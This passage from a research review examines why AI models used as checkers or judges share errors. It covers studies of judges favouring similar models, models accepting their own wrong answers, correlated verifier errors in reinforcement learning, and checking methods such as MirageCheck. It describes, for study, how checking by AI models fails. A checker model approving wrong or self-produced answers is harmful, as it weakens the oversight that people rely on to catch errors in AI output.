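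The researchers then had nine models judge written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was right more often on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). The similarity scores were based on the options the models chose, not their wording, so shared beliefs seem a likelier cause than shared style.

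Across 130 models from 2024 and earlier, more accurate models were also more similar to other developers' models. Goel and colleagues did not establish the cause of this correlation. If the trend continues, replacing a checker with a more capable one from another company will add less independence than the change of company suggests.

### Mistakes that particular models share

Replacing a checker with another model doesn't help with wrong answers that all models tend to give. It helps only with mistakes that some models share and others don't. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured the mistakes that only some models share, using 38 models and ten benchmarks, with five attempts at each question.

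For each pair of models, the study took the cases where at least one was wrong and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. The other 36 models provided the baseline. Suppose two models are each wrong 40% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 25% of the cases where at least one is. If other models' wrong answers match half the time, the expected rate of identical errors is 12.5%. An observed rate of 25% then gives a corrected score of (0.25 − 0.125) / (1 − 0.125) = 0.14, which is close to the average in the study's data.

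They also tested whether the models' writing could predict which pairs share mistakes. This would be useful for choosing checkers, because it requires no questions with known answers. Their method compresses texts from two models, first separately and then together. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, the distance between two texts is

(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y).

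If two texts compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 760 bytes together, the distance between them is (760 − 400)/500, or 0.72. Texts that share more patterns would compress better together and have a smaller distance. Tieman and Markou subtracted the part of the distance that was still predictable after they shuffled the bytes of each text, leaving the part due to the order of the characters.

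The average score for shared mistakes fell from 0.167 among the pairs closest on this measure to 0.086 among those furthest apart. When pairs were compared by the meaning of their texts instead, the averages were almost the same, at 0.141 and 0.139. So two models can write about different things in response to the same request and still fail together. But the measure is a rough guide, since its rank correlation with shared mistakes, after allowing for accuracy and meaning, was only −0.22 and was clearly distinguishable from zero on four of the ten benchmarks. The models also worked without tools, so the result may not apply to agents.

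### Several answers to one question

Errors can be correlated across answers as well as across checkers. When a checker scores a group of answers to one question during reinforcement learning, averaging over the group reduces the effect of its mistakes only if those mistakes are reasonably independent.

*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) examined 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics questions, written by a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The checkers were simple programs that compared each final answer with a known one. They can reject a right answer because of its form, and a model that writes one answer in an unusual form is likely to write the others that way too. The correlation of errors within a group was 0.53, so by the formula for panels, eight answers were equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was close to zero for answers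 with units and 0.69 for answers with square roots.

These errors waste training data more than they mislead the model. If the program rejects all eight correct answers to a question, they receive the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that question. Xin also did not separate the effects of shared forms and difficulty. If a program makes more errors on some questions than others, errors will cluster within groups even if the eight answers have nothing else in common.

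### Leniency, self-preference and own errors

A model may approve its own wrong answer for at least three reasons. It may be lenient and accept most wrong answers, whoever produced them. It may favour answers in its own style, right or wrong. Or it may be especially bad at spotting its own errors, for example because the misunderstanding that produced an error also makes the error look right. The table gives invented acceptance rates for each kind of checker.

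| Checker | Own right answers | Others' right answers | Own wrong answers | Others' wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95% | 95% | 70% | 70% |
| Favours its own style | 95% | 85% | 70% | 60% |
| Accepts its own errors | 90% | 90% | 70% | 50% |

All three checkers accept 70% of their own wrong answers, so an experiment in which models check only their own answers can't distinguish them. The remedy depends on the cause. A lenient checker needs stricter instructions or a replacement, and removing stylistic cues might help one that favours its own style, but neither remedy would correct a shared misunderstanding. None of these problems involves deliberate collusion, in which a checker recognizes an error and approves the answer anyway.

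Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, ran an experiment that can separate leniency from the other two. Six open models answered questions about medical images from five datasets. Each model then judged all the wrong answers from all six, 20,394 in total, without being told who had written them and without any record of an earlier conversation. The researchers fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that also allows for differences between individual questions:

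log-odds of acceptance = checker + producer + dataset + own-answer effect.

The checker term measures how lenient a checker is, and the producer term measures how convincing a model's errors are to all checkers. The own-answer effect is the difference in acceptance that these terms leave unexplained when a model checks its own answers. It was positive for all six models, with odds ratios from 2.3 to 8.5. A checker that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept 70% of its own comparable wrong answers at an odds ratio of 2.3, and 89% at 8.5.

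This rules out leniency as the whole explanation, but models could still favor their own style even when the author's name is hidden. Jin and colleagues therefore ran another test on 1,200 answers, half of them right. On average, the models accepted their own answers more often than others' answers, by 10.5 percentage points when the answers were right and by 17.6 points when they were wrong. The 7.1-point difference suggests that models are especially prone to accept their own errors, beyond a general preference for their own answers.

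The evidence for that last step is fairly weak. None of the six models individually showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. The result also depends on whether the preference is measured in percentage points or odds. An odds ratio of 2.1 adds only 5 points when a checker accepts 90% of other models' right answers, but 18 points when the acceptance rate is 50%. A general preference of constant strength in odds could therefore look larger in percentage points for wrong answers. Measured in odds, four of the six models showed no extra preference for their own wrong answers.

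The numbers are also a poor guide to other kinds of work. The models were small, with at most about 8 billion parameters, and were wrong more often than right. Checking was unusually hard for them because a model that can't detect an abnormality when it answers may also fail to detect it when it checks. Five models had false acceptance rates 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general images than on medical ones. In programming, a checker can run the code and get evidence that doesn't depend on the producer's misunderstanding. The experiment's design is more widely useful than its percentages because anyone with several models and a set of known errors can repeat it.

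### Fresh contexts and second attempts

Giving the checker a fresh context, without the conversation in which the producer worked, is a simple precaution that keeps it from reading the producer's justifications, which misled some judges of web agents. This clearly isn't enough, because the models in the medical experiment had fresh contexts and still accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. A fresh context may still help somewhat, but Jin and colleagues did not test checkers that could see the earlier conversation, so their experiment doesn't show whether it does.

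Hiding the answer as well and having the model solve the question again did not help much either. The new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it in 79.0% of cases. In a closer look at 1,503 wrong answers, only 8.3% of the second attempts were right.

A similar method worked much better for Zhou on school mathematics, probably because the producer had answered without reasoning, while the judge could work through the problem. Looking at the same image again with the same ability is less useful, because it rarely succeeds where the first attempt failed.

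Changing the instructions has little effect on correlation. In Kohli's experiment, rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the options or adding randomness to the models' answers left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. When the judges reasoned in writing before answering, their errors became more correlated, and the effective number fell to 1.94.

### A different model family

If a model tends to miss its own errors, the obvious remedy is to have another model check its outputs. How much this helps depends on how different the other model is. The table shows the correlations within and between model families that Kohli and *SynthAVE* report. It also shows the share of wrong outputs that would pass two checkers with these correlations if each checker missed 20% of wrong outputs.

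| Study | Pair of checkers | Correlation | Wrong outputs that pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Same family | 0.44 | 11.0% |
| Kohli | Different families | 0.39 | 10.2% |
| *SynthAVE* | Same family | 0.53 | 12.5% |
| *SynthAVE* | Different families | 0.34 | 9.4% |

With independent checkers, 4% would pass. Choosing a checker from a different family therefore helps a little, but most of the correlation remains. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The effect may be larger in *SynthAVE* because some of its judges from the same family seem to differ mainly in their prompts.

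Kohli tried giving more weight to the votes of accurate judges and using a statistical method to estimate each judge's error rates from the votes alone. These methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors, because no weighting can correct a mistake that all the judges share.

### Different information

A checker can avoid sharing the producer's misunderstanding if it has evidence that the producer lacked or ignored. Jin and colleagues tested this with questions that asked whether a marked region was in the left or right half of an image, or in the upper or lower half. Some checkers also received one true coordinate of the region's centre. When the coordinate answered the question, 57% of all attempts gave a correct verdict, compared with 48% without any coordinate. When the coordinate was on the other axis, and so irrelevant, the figure was 44%. The extra information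 helped only when it was relevant to the question, and even then the models often failed to use it.

The researchers built a checking method called MirageCheck on this idea. When a model accepts an answer, it also solves the question again without seeing that answer. If the two answers differ, the model writes a narrow question about what in the image would distinguish them. A fresh copy of the model answers this question from the image without seeing either of the earlier answers, and another copy decides which of them the observation supports. The second attempt determines what to look for but doesn't count as a vote.

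The results on one of the five datasets show what each part of the method contributes.

| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary check | 72.5% | 14.8% |
| Ordinary check, and a second attempt must agree | 64.9% | 18.7% |
| MirageCheck | 40.3% | 31.4% |

When an answer is accepted, the odds that it is right rise by a factor of about 1.2 with the ordinary check, 1.3 with the second attempt and 1.7 with MirageCheck. MirageCheck is a clear improvement, given that the same model does every step, but it is still a poor filter and takes about nine model calls per answer.

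Tools such as compilers and proof assistants give a checker more independent information, because they don't learn from the same text as the producer. But a model can reintroduce the shared error through what it supplies to the tool. If a producer misreads a requirement and then writes the tests, its program may pass because the tests contain the same misreading. Writing specifications in two dissimilar languages reduced identical errors only modestly, since the same model wrote both.

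### A different checker or a stronger one

Independence is worth little if the independent checker rarely notices anything. Suppose the first checker misses 20% of errors, and the choice for a second one is between a similar model that also misses 20%, with ρ = 0.5, and a weaker but different model. With the similar model, 12% of errors pass both. If the two checkers have different miss rates m₁ and m₂, the share that passes both is

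m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

A weaker model with fully independent errors would be better if it missed fewer than 60%. But the correlations between families are well above zero, and at ρ = 0.3 the weaker model would have to miss fewer than about 32%. So a moderately weaker checker from another family can be worth using, but a much weaker one probably isn't.

Kohli's results show that weaker judges can make a majority vote less accurate than the best judge alone. On one dataset, the best judge was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%, because judges that shared the same errors could outvote it. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, those more accurate than the grader scored lower than they deserved, because it marked correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

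There is also evidence that less accurate checkers can improve a panel. Li and colleagues started from panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members to make the panel more varied. The judges they removed ranked between 1st and 6th in accuracy, and those they added ranked between 15th and 32nd, but the accuracy of the majority vote rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. Removing the more accurate judges did little harm because they had mostly duplicated others that stayed on the panel.

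Goel and colleagues found something similar when they trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models with 1 to 3 billion. The larger models gained more on tasks where the two models' errors had been less alike, even after allowing for the difference in accuracy, so a smaller model's labels can evidently contain information that a larger model lacks.

These findings are compatible, because a less accurate checker helps only if it is right on the items where the others fail. Neither its overall accuracy nor its maker is enough to tell whether it is. Li and colleagues chose their replacements using known answers, and doing the same requires a set of outputs whose errors people have already found.
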